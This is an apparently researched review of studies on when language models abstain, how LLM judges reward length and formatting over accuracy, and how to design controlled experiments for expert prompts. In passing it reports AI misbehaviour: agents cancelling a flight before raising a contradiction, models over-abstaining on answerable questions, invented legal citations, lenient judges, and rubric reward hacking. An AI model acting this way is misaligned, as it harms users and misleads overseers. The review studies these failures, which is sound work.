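GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, measured by token probability, predicted which questions it would skip in the second. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence was a much better predictor than question difficulty.

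To test whether confidence caused the decision to answer or abstain, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions it was sure about and questions it was less sure about, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most.

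But GPT-4o chose rather poorly which answers to withhold. The prompt removed 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones, which is only slightly better than chance. The model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. If these probabilities follow the usual bell curves, withholding the 566 least confident answers would have left about 410 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A program that applies a cut-off to token probabilities could therefore do much better than a warning in the prompt, at least for short factual questions and models whose token probabilities are available.

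Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. They conclude that the models combined the threshold with their confidence to decide whether to answer, but the exact wording of the instruction mattered. The instruction they used for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so they had another model write 20 rewordings. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the wording with the highest abstention rate.

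GPT-4o did not follow the threshold exactly either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), it abstained on 47% of the questions when told to abstain if its confidence was below 10%. Each question had four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and GPT-4o should have answered all of them.

Moon found an even weaker response to thresholds in twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The table shows their average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions. In every row except the fourth, the prompt told the models to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right.

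| Prompt | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The 75% rule | 20% |
| The same rule, expressed as points lost for wrong answers | 24% |
| The 75% rule and a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The 75% rule and "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the last prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Without the "I abstain" line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Abstention seems to have depended on whether the prompt mentioned abstaining, and hardly at all on the threshold. Larger models may do better. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although still not enough.

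Experts often ask for short answers in their prompts, but this can make a model answer questions it would otherwise decline. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of the questions. With "Keep your reply to a few words" added to the prompt, it answered more than 93%.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, by asking it separately whether each answer was correct and using graded examples to convert its response to a probability. With this method and a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. The outside threshold scored better under the rule, but when the graded examples came from a different set of questions, it could do worse than never answering.

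### More caution without better discrimination

More abstention is useful only if models abstain mainly when they should. To test this, researchers need to give the same instruction in cases that the model should answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) did not do this. It told models that one of the options stood for a missing answer or insufficient information, but only when the researchers had removed something. The reminder itself may have prompted the models to look for a gap.

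Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They gave eight recent models 194 questions based on Arctic research, each in two versions. One included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both offered the option "I abstain from answering".

When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Abstention therefore depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. Some of the abstentions the researchers counted as mistakes were probably sensible, since abstaining is reasonable in both versions when a model hasn't learned an obscure finding. Astra abstained the most, but it also had the best overall score.

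Prompts seem to have a similar effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* compared vague instructions, explicit instructions, and explicit instructions with a rule for when the model is unsure, such as "refuse by default". The last kind closely resembles permission to abstain. As the instructions became clearer, the 13 models refused more readily (their criterion for refusing fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36), but their discriminability, d′, stayed almost the same (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). Models had a slightly lower d′ when instructed to answer only if the evidence supported it than when instructed to answer directly where possible.

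These results concern refusals of unsafe requests, and spotting a request for help with a crime is a different task from spotting a missing kidney test result. The three strongest models also judged only 28 to 30 requests each, so the study can't show that an evidence check leaves d′ unchanged in medicine.

Afrasyab's figures give rough estimates of d′ and the criterion for that case. With the evidence check, appropriate abstentions on the 1,200 items rose from 32.8% to 66.9%, and abstentions on complete cases rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. This puts d′ at about 0.7 with the standard prompt and 0.5 with the evidence check, with the criterion moving by about 1 towards abstaining. The two rates come from different judges and different mixes of cases and models, so the small fall in d′ means little. But the large shift in the criterion fits the results on refusals.

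A prompt can also make a model overcorrect. In *Represented but misread*, models judged whether an AI had written a text, and most chat models changed their answers more than a stated base rate justified. If a pharmacist's prompt says that half of all medicine lists are incomplete, a model might likewise question nearly every list.

An item checklist could in principle work better than a general instruction to be cautious, because it ties abstention to whether a specific fact is present. If the checklist includes kidney function and the result is in the notes, that item gives the model no reason to abstain. An experiment could test this by comparing the checklist with an equally long list of irrelevant items, both on cases that include the needed fact and on cases that lack it.

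### Stopping before an irreversible step

A model that uses tools can do harm before it reports a problem. *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the model should carry out one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

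The models were fairly good at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, getting both tasks right in 67% of pairs. They did much worse when sources contradicted each other (28%). For problems that emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the model had seen the warning sign in a tool's output. Being better at the tasks did not make models better at recognising when to stop.

When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. The benchmark did not test whether a checklist prevents this, but the result suggests that a model that can enter approvals in the patient record should be told to go through the pharmacist's checklist first, and to leave the record unchanged while any item is missing.

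## How professional wording misleads graders and readers

Afrasyab's two model judges disagreed about how many answers were unsafe. Many other experiments on prompts also depend on a grader's opinion, and an expert-written prompt can raise grades without making answers more accurate, because it tends to add headings, technical terms, detail and caveats to them.

Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a patient on simvastatin can also take clarithromycin for seven days. The right answer is no, because clarithromycin can raise simvastatin to dangerous levels. These two invented answers both get it wrong:

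- **Plain:** "Yes, the patient can take both for a week."
- **Professional:** "*Assessment:* Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and may raise simvastatin exposure, but the course is short. *Recommendation:* Continue simvastatin and dispense clarithromycin as prescribed. *Monitoring:* Ask the patient to report muscle pain, weakness or dark urine. The risk is higher over the age of 65 and with impaired kidney function. *Note:* Individual factors may vary."

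A grader might use a marking scheme like this one, which is also invented.

| Criterion | Points available | Plain | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to give both drugs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the enzyme involved | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lists the warning symptoms | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says which patients are at higher risk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is easy to follow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 6 |

The added details are true, so the grader has made no mistake, but a pharmacist who followed either answer would dispense the same dangerous combination. The note at the end could also distort a count of confident errors, because a lenient grader might read it as doubt even though it would apply to any prescription.

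Real marking schemes can favour longer answers in the same way. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with written grading criteria, 76.1% of the criteria reward an answer for including something and 22.5% concern things it should leave out, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An extra sentence therefore has more chances to gain points than to lose them.

### What graders reward

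*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how much form affects the choices of five model judges when the content is the same. In one test, the judges compared a plain answer with a version in Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. In another, they compared an answer with a version almost three times as long that added no facts. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge chose the Markdown or longer version than the plain or shorter one.

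| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

Markdown could be easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Newer model judges may behave differently, and two people are too few to show what readers generally prefer.

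The judges did recognise when length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete versions in 88% to 100% of cases. But judges can go wrong when the incorrect answer looks more informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images. When the wrong answer looked more informative in 32% of pairs, the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

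There is less evidence on confident tone. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that model judges can mistake an assertive tone for professional credibility. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also lists a preference for confident wrong answers, but describes its size only as "variable". Mammen and colleagues found that a physician's title can sway a model answering a question, but they did not test models as graders.

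A language model can grade far too generously even when it has the correct solution. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that settles disputes over public contracts. In one part, each model wrote a judgment on a case. The official exam committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

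| Model | Substance (of 90), committee | Substance, GPT-4o | Style (of 10), committee | Style, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

A model needed a total of 50 points to pass. The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed them easily. For the use of legal provisions, some of which did not exist, the committee gave every model zero and GPT-4o gave each model 28 points. The results don't prove that polished style caused the high marks, because GPT-4o may have missed the legal errors. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter.

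A newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came closer to expert graders on open-ended questions from Polish medical exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports agreement of 0.649, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they disagreed, the experts tended to focus on clinically or linguistically relevant errors, while the judge relied more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer. An answer full of the right terms could therefore score well even if its conclusion was wrong.

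Human experts also respond to presentation. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own questions and chose between the answers of two models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, and bold text and lists also predicted which answer clinicians chose. Among the 153 choices that came with a reason, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy.

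However, style made little difference to which models ranked highest. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the new ratings correlated at 0.96 with the old ones, although the leading model fell to third place. Length no longer had a clear effect once they accounted for the other features. A style preference may matter more when a researcher compares two prompts for the same model, where the real difference may be small, than when models differ a lot in quality.

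### Corrections

A simple correction is to have the judge reason before it gives a verdict. In Soumik's experiment, this cut the preference for Markdown from 76 to 60 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A more elaborate method added scoring criteria and showed the answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's preference for Markdown also rose slightly, to 73 points.

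Giving judges scoring criteria doesn't remove the problem either. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), judges that used criteria generally chose the better answer less often after the worse one was made longer or formatted in Markdown.

HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench based on clinicians' questions, has a formula to correct for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

The score runs from 0 to 1, the length is in characters, and c is 0.0000294, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points on a 100-point scale. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores before and after this correction for two leading models without reasoning.

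| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Average length implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | about 5,500 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | about 3,100 characters |

The correction reverses the order of the two models. Other researchers now report the adjusted score too, for example in *InclusionMed* (2026). But the formula penalises a necessary safety warning as much as filler of the same length. It also wouldn't catch a short answer that earns points for terminology but reaches the wrong conclusion.

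Another approach is to rewrite all answers in one style before grading them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested how this affects judges' preference for their own answers. Rewriting reduced the measured bias from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Rewriting also can't fix grading errors that come from misinterpreting the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 student solutions to mathematics problems that a model judge had misgraded by a wide margin. After the researchers rewrote the solutions in a standard format, the judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by a wide margin.

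Using several judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 HealthBench verdicts that one judge got wrong. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

In fact-level scoring, a grader checks each claim or citation separately and counts the false ones, rather than relying on an overall impression. This takes more work, but an answer's headings don't affect whether a citation is false. Someone still has to check the final conclusion, since every fact in the professional answer about clarithromycin could be true and the conclusion still wrong.

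### Scores that mix accuracy with presentation

Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, scored accuracy and overall quality separately. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs and short histories of 300 mouth lesions, and it returned up to three diagnoses with probabilities for each. One prompt asked for the diagnoses directly, another told the model to reason step by step without showing its reasoning, and a third told it to criticise its provisional diagnosis before confirming or revising it. None of the prompts supplied expert knowledge of mouth disease.

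Biopsies showed whether the diagnoses were right. Two pathologists who did not know the true diagnosis or the prompt also gave each answer up to two points for each of five qualities: correctness, clinical plausibility, breadth, logical use of probabilities and clear terminology.

| | Direct | Step by step | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score (of 10) | 7.6 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| First diagnosis right | 49% | 55% | 49% |
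| Right diagnosis among the three | 70% | 82% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.291 | 0.238 | 0.258 |

The step-by-step prompt scored significantly higher for quality than the direct prompt, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The step-by-step answers were also about twice as long, at 152 tokens compared with 72. The direct prompt averaged 7.6 out of 10 for quality, although its first diagnosis was wrong about half the time.

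These results don't show that accuracy stayed the same. The counts printed with the statistical tests fit a sample of about 33 cases, not 300, and a test on so few cases could easily miss a real improvement. The quality score also includes correctness and breadth, so part of its rise may come from more lists containing the right diagnosis.

Esmaeilzadeh (2025), in *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, compared six kinds of prompt on five invented patient cases. Three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered each case once per prompt, which gave 15 answers per prompt. The best-scoring prompt instructed the model to monitor its own thinking and consider possible biases and uncertainties. It scored 73.2 out of 110, compared with 64.8 for a direct request, but only 25 of the 110 points were for diagnosis.

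| What the clinicians scored | Maximum | Direct request | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 25 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| Ethics and transparent reasoning | 25 | 14.2 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 25 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| Communication and empathy | 20 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Usefulness and lack of bias | 15 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Reported total | 110 | 64.8 | 73.2 |

The parts of the self-monitoring score add up to 76.2, but the reported total is 73.2, so the overall gain was either 8.4 or 11.4 points. Diagnosis accounted for 2.4 points of that gain. This may not reflect more correct diagnoses, because a correct diagnosis earned the full 25 points only if the reasoning was comprehensive. A prompt that asks a model to discuss its uncertainties is also likely to raise its transparency score, whether or not its diagnoses improve.

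Esmaeilzadeh had someone standardise or remove formatting cues before grading, so headings probably explain little of the gain. But the clinicians had no training in spotting hallucinations or overconfidence, and no one checked for them systematically, so the higher score is weak evidence about confident errors.

Choi and colleagues graded the reasoning in the Japanese bar exam answers separately from the citations that their law graduate checked. Law professors and other faculty experts scored each answer out of 100 for its legal analysis, structure and clarity. The models answered 21 questions under each of three prompts.

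| Model and measure | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and relevant statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, score | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, false citations | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |
| o3, score | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| o3, false citations | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o, score | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
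| GPT-4o, false citations | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |

A single overall score would have hidden how often the models made false citations. Sample answers raised Claude's score by 8 points but more than doubled its false citations, mainly because it cited more law. Adding the statutes raised the score again and cut the false citations by about two-thirds. Given only the question, o3 scored much higher than GPT-4o even though it made about 20 times as many false citations.

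The experts' comments suggest that the sample answers mostly improved form. Among answers with comments, the share with complaints about format fell from 27.8% to 6.3%, while the share with complaints about applying the law to the facts fell only from 36.1% to 31.3%. The first figure in each pair is based on 36 answers and the second on 32, and only one expert graded each subject, so the smaller change could easily be due to chance.

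### Whether visible reasoning helps readers

A doctor or lawyer who uses a model is, in effect, also grading its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in.

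| What the radiologists saw | Average length | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons | 209 words | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

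Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant compared with working alone. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors recognise when the model is wrong.

The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. These percentages are rough, because the model was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these cases were not always the same across formats. A radiologist might also reach the same wrong diagnosis without the model.

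Part of the benefit came from the model being right more often when it reasoned. In an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little or no explanation, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. But this analysis left out the cases where the format could have made the most difference. An analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured the reasoning.

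Some evidence also suggests that the radiologists did not check the reasoning closely. When the model reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the explanation. But a reader who relied on the explanation could learn something false from it. The written steps also may not be what led the model to its answer.

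The ranked list is the clearest sign that a professional format can persuade readers. Doctors often work with such lists, and this one was about as long as the step-by-step reasoning, so length alone can't explain why radiologists followed its mistakes so much more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so asking users which they preferred would not have revealed the problem.

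Patients' opinions can be equally uninformative about clinical quality. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a structured assistant with an ordinary chatbot built on the same model. Both clinicians and participants rated the structured assistant higher overall, but their ratings were not significantly correlated.

Readers can use visible reasoning to find mistakes if they have the knowledge and time to check it. The Polish exam committee also thought at first that the models' judgments were legally sound, and found the invented provisions and contradictions only when it read more closely. A pharmacist can use an interaction table to check the claim that a seven-day course is too short to matter, but a patient who reads the same answer may notice only that it mentions the right enzyme and symptoms.

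## Experiments that separate knowledge from answer style

To find out whether her prompt made the model more knowledgeable or only made its answers more polished, a pharmacist can compare the model's answers to the full prompt with its answers to versions that each leave out one part.

A prompt produces a knowledge gain if it gives the model a fact it lacked, or gets it to apply a fact it had learned but wouldn't otherwise have used. For example, a prompt can state a hospital's own dosing rule, which the model has no other way to get. The model has probably already learned that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin, and may only need an instruction to check for drug interactions. In both cases it should get more questions right even when it has to answer every one, which it can't achieve just by being more cautious or wording its answers differently.

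More correct answers don't by themselves show that the expert's knowledge was necessary, because the prompt's headings or its request to reason may be enough to help the model recall a fact it already has. The experiment also has to show that the expert's content caused the improvement.

### Eight versions of one prompt

| Version | What the model receives with each case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
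| Plain | "Is this prescription safe?" | The starting point |
| Full expert prompt | The pharmacist's rules, steps, checklist and permission to abstain | The total effect |
| Headings only | "Medicines", "Clearance", "Interactions" and "Verdict", with nothing under them | Whether the layout is enough |
| Another field | Equally long instructions, in the same layout, for inspecting fire doors | Whether any long, orderly text has the effect |
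| Facts deleted | The full prompt with some rules replaced by neutral text | Whether the gain depends on those rules |
| Facts altered | The full prompt with some rules changed, for fictional patients | Whether the answers follow the rules |
| Abstention only | The plain question and permission to abstain | How much comes from caution |
| Model-written | A general prompt for checking prescriptions, written by a model | Whether the prompt needed an expert |

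The text about fire doors is the placebo prompt. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends this kind of control for studies that attribute changes inside a model to the examples in its prompt, because prompt length can also cause such changes.

However, a placebo prompt can do harm. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model's accuracy fell when its prompt contained solutions to unrelated problems, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer from those solutions. An expert prompt could therefore beat the placebo without helping, so the pharmacist also needs to compare it with the plain prompt.

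The researcher should choose which rules to delete at random, so that she doesn't just pick the ones she expects to matter. Accuracy should then fall on questions that need a deleted rule and stay the same on the others. She should look at these questions separately because one rule can help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a rule telling a model to check that names match contacts before it requests a payment. Its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, −0.67 on single-app tasks, and −0.03 overall.

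One test alters a fact in the prompt to see whether the model uses it. For example, the original prompt might include a rule to halve a drug's dose when kidney function is below 30 mL/min, and the altered version might raise the threshold to 45. For a fictional patient with a kidney function of 40, the original rule calls for the full dose and the altered rule for half. The model's answer will change if it uses the prompt but not if it answers from memory. With an invented drug, the test shows only whether the model can apply a rule it has just read. Using a real drug in a fictional hospital also shows whether the rule overrides what the model learned in training.

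Researchers have built similar material for other purposes. *PROSE* (2026) used a model to rewrite criminal cases so that the charge no longer held, for example by turning an attack into self-defence, while changing as little else as possible. The rewritten cases could not contain phrases such as "not guilty", which would have given away the answer. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) used GPT-4o to write false answers and invent references to support them, then used a fresh session of the model to check that each pair was consistent. In pharmacy, a person should check the altered cases too, since an accidental second change could alter the right dose.

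Comparing the pharmacist's prompt with the model-written prompt is fair only if the model gets the same practice questions and as many rounds of revision as she does. Otherwise, her prompt might perform better because she spent longer improving it.

### Questions, answers and grading

The pharmacist then sorts her questions into four groups.

| | The prompt covers the question | The prompt doesn't cover it |
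|---|---|---|
| The model usually gets it right | Shows whether the rules do harm | Shows whether the extra text distracts the model |
| The model usually gets it wrong | Shows whether supplied facts help | Shows whether the headings or steps help by themselves |

Facts in the prompt should help mainly in the bottom left group. If accuracy rises just as much on questions the prompt doesn't cover, the facts are probably not the reason.

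She needs to sort the questions using separate runs of the plain prompt, not the runs she later compares with the other prompts. Suppose the model guesses on some questions and is right half the time. If she sorts by a single run, the questions it guessed wrong will go into the bottom row. On the next run it will get about half of them right, which would look like a large improvement even if the new prompt had no effect.

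The model answers each question in two formats. In one, it must always give a verdict, so any additional right answers can't come from withholding the hard cases. In the other, every prompt offers "no verdict" as an option. Comparing the two gives the measures of discrimination and caution described earlier. When a verdict is required, the pharmacist removes the permission to abstain from her prompt. This makes the "abstention only" version identical to the plain one and leaves 15 different combinations of prompt and answer format.

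A program can grade verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe". For written answers, a second model should rewrite everything in the same short format, so that graders can't tell which prompt produced which answer. The rewriting could remove a hedge, so someone has to record beforehand whether each answer abstains or expresses doubt. It could also correct a mistake, so the pharmacist should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals. Finally, she can ask the graders to guess which prompt each answer came from. If they do better than chance, the rewriting hasn't removed all the differences in style.

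### What each explanation predicts

The next table gives predictions for covered questions that the model usually gets wrong. "More" and "same" mean more right answers than with the plain prompt, or the same number, when the model has to answer. The row for altered facts shows what happens to the answer when the rule changes. The last row applies when the model may abstain, and compares its error rate with the full prompt's at the same coverage.

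| Prompt | The expert's facts help | Field headings help | Any long, orderly text helps | Only caution changes | Only wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expert prompt | More | More | More | Same | Same |
| Headings only | Same | More | Same | Same | Same |
| Another field | Same | Same | More | Same | Same |
| Facts deleted | Same | More | More | Same | Same |
| Facts altered | Answer changes | No change | No change | No change | No change |
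| Model-written | Fewer than the full prompt | As many as the full prompt | As many as the full prompt | Same | Same |
| Abstention only | Higher error rate | Higher error rate | Higher error rate | Equal | Equal |

The last two columns look alike here, but only caution lowers coverage when the model may abstain.

Real prompts will probably show a mixture of knowledge and style effects. Suppose the model gets 30% of these questions right with the plain prompt, 80% with the full prompt, 40% with only the headings, 30% with the text about fire doors and 41% when the relevant rules are missing. About 10 points of the 50-point gain would then come from the headings and most of the other 40 from the rules.

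Altering a rule in the prompt tests whether the model follows it. But a model might follow an altered rule perfectly and still gain nothing from the real rule, because it already knew the real one. Deleting the rule shows whether it made a difference.

### How many questions the experiment needs

The model answers each question under both of the prompts being compared. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that all the information about which prompt is better comes from the discordant pairs, the questions that the model gets right under only one of the two prompts. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, checks whether these questions are split between the two prompts more unevenly than chance would explain.

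The number of questions needed is

N = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − Δ²))² / Δ²

D is the share of questions with different results, and Δ is the share that improve minus the share that worsen. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. Medical researchers use the same formula, for example to compare two screening tools in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

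Suppose the expert prompt improves 10% of the answers and worsens 5%. Then D is 0.15 and Δ is 0.05, so

N = (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

Answers would improve on about 47 of the 470 questions and worsen on 23. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a slightly simpler formula, which yields 463 questions instead of 470.

| Questions that improve | Questions that worsen | Net gain | Questions needed |
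|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5 points | 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1,100 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 3,530 |

The same net gain is harder to detect when the prompt changes more answers both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The pharmacist would need many more questions if each prompt were tested on a different set. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would then take about 1,250 questions per prompt.

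Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Many are designed for separate groups, and users adjust the result for paired data by multiplying it by one minus the correlation. With three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala compared, this gives only about half the number needed, so the pharmacist would stop at around 230 questions.

Sorting the questions can reduce the number needed much more. Suppose all the improvements occur on covered questions that the model usually gets wrong, and that these make up a quarter of the test. For 10% of all answers to improve, 40% of the answers in this group must improve. If 5% of them worsen, as in the other groups, the formula gives only 27 questions for this group. The formula is rough for such small numbers, so 40 would be safer. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing models' fairness, sets a useful minimum of 25 pairs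 per group. Its software labels smaller groups "insufficient sample" and doesn't run a significance test on them.

More comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. If the pharmacist plans to compare her prompt with five others, she can lower the significance level for each comparison to 1%, which raises the number of questions she needs from 470 to about 700. The choice of test matters less, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact McNemar test has noticeably less power than the standard and "mid-p" versions.

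### Held-out questions, repeated runs and registration

The pharmacist will want to improve her prompt by trying it on practice cases, but she can't reuse those cases in the test, because she might have added a sentence that fixes one of them and helps with nothing else. The test should apply the same rules to new patients, and ideally a colleague would write the questions without seeing the prompt. The model that writes the rival prompt should also see only the practice cases.

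A model can give different answers to the same question, so each question should be asked several times under each prompt. With 700 questions, 15 combinations and five runs of each, the experiment would produce 52,500 answers. The pharmacist can take the most common verdict from each set of five and apply the formula as before. But running 47 questions ten times is no substitute for 470 different questions, because the extra runs provide no information about other patients.

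Ten cases that all test the clarithromycin rule also provide less evidence than ten cases about different rules. In Kotawala's analysis of a leaderboard of ten models tested on 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably. The number rose to six after an adjustment for questions being grouped by subject.

Registering the experiment in advance means publishing the plan, with a date that others can verify, before collecting the results. The plan should state the main comparisons, the number of questions, the grading rules and the reasons for excluding an answer. Without this plan, the pharmacist could try many comparisons and report only the one that favours her prompt.

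She should also state the smallest difference that would matter to her, such as 5 points. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two prompts are equally good. To claim that they are, she would need a confidence interval entirely between −5 and +5 points.

### Studies that used such controls

Three studies compared added instructions with a placebo of similar length. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested skill files for data work, such as cleaning tables and choosing statistical tests. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a coding skill, inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper, that tells the model to treat its program as a theory and try to refute it. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on tasks that depend on a rule or detail the models could not know.

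| Tasks | No added text | Placebo | Headings only | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data work, nine model configurations | 68.3% | 66.9% | not tested | 67.5% |
| Python problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Python problems, a very small model, best of eight attempts | 34.8% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Tasks with invented rules, four models | 0% | 0% | not tested | 72–100% |
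| Details from published studies, four models | 0% | 0% | not tested | 61–78% |

Huang compared the data-science files with a placebo, a guide to setting up office supplies. Out of 504 combinations of task and model, 26 succeeded only with the data-science files and 23 only with the placebo. Removing the worked examples, the reference notes or both made little difference, with pass rates between 67.3% and 68.5%.

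Some files gave general advice that conflicted with the task. One task required filling in missing ages with the median, but the reference notes recommended copying a neighbouring value, and the output followed the notes. Huang then added a sentence saying that the task takes priority. This recovered 12 of the 23 successes lost with the full files, but 12 other combinations that had passed with the files now failed.

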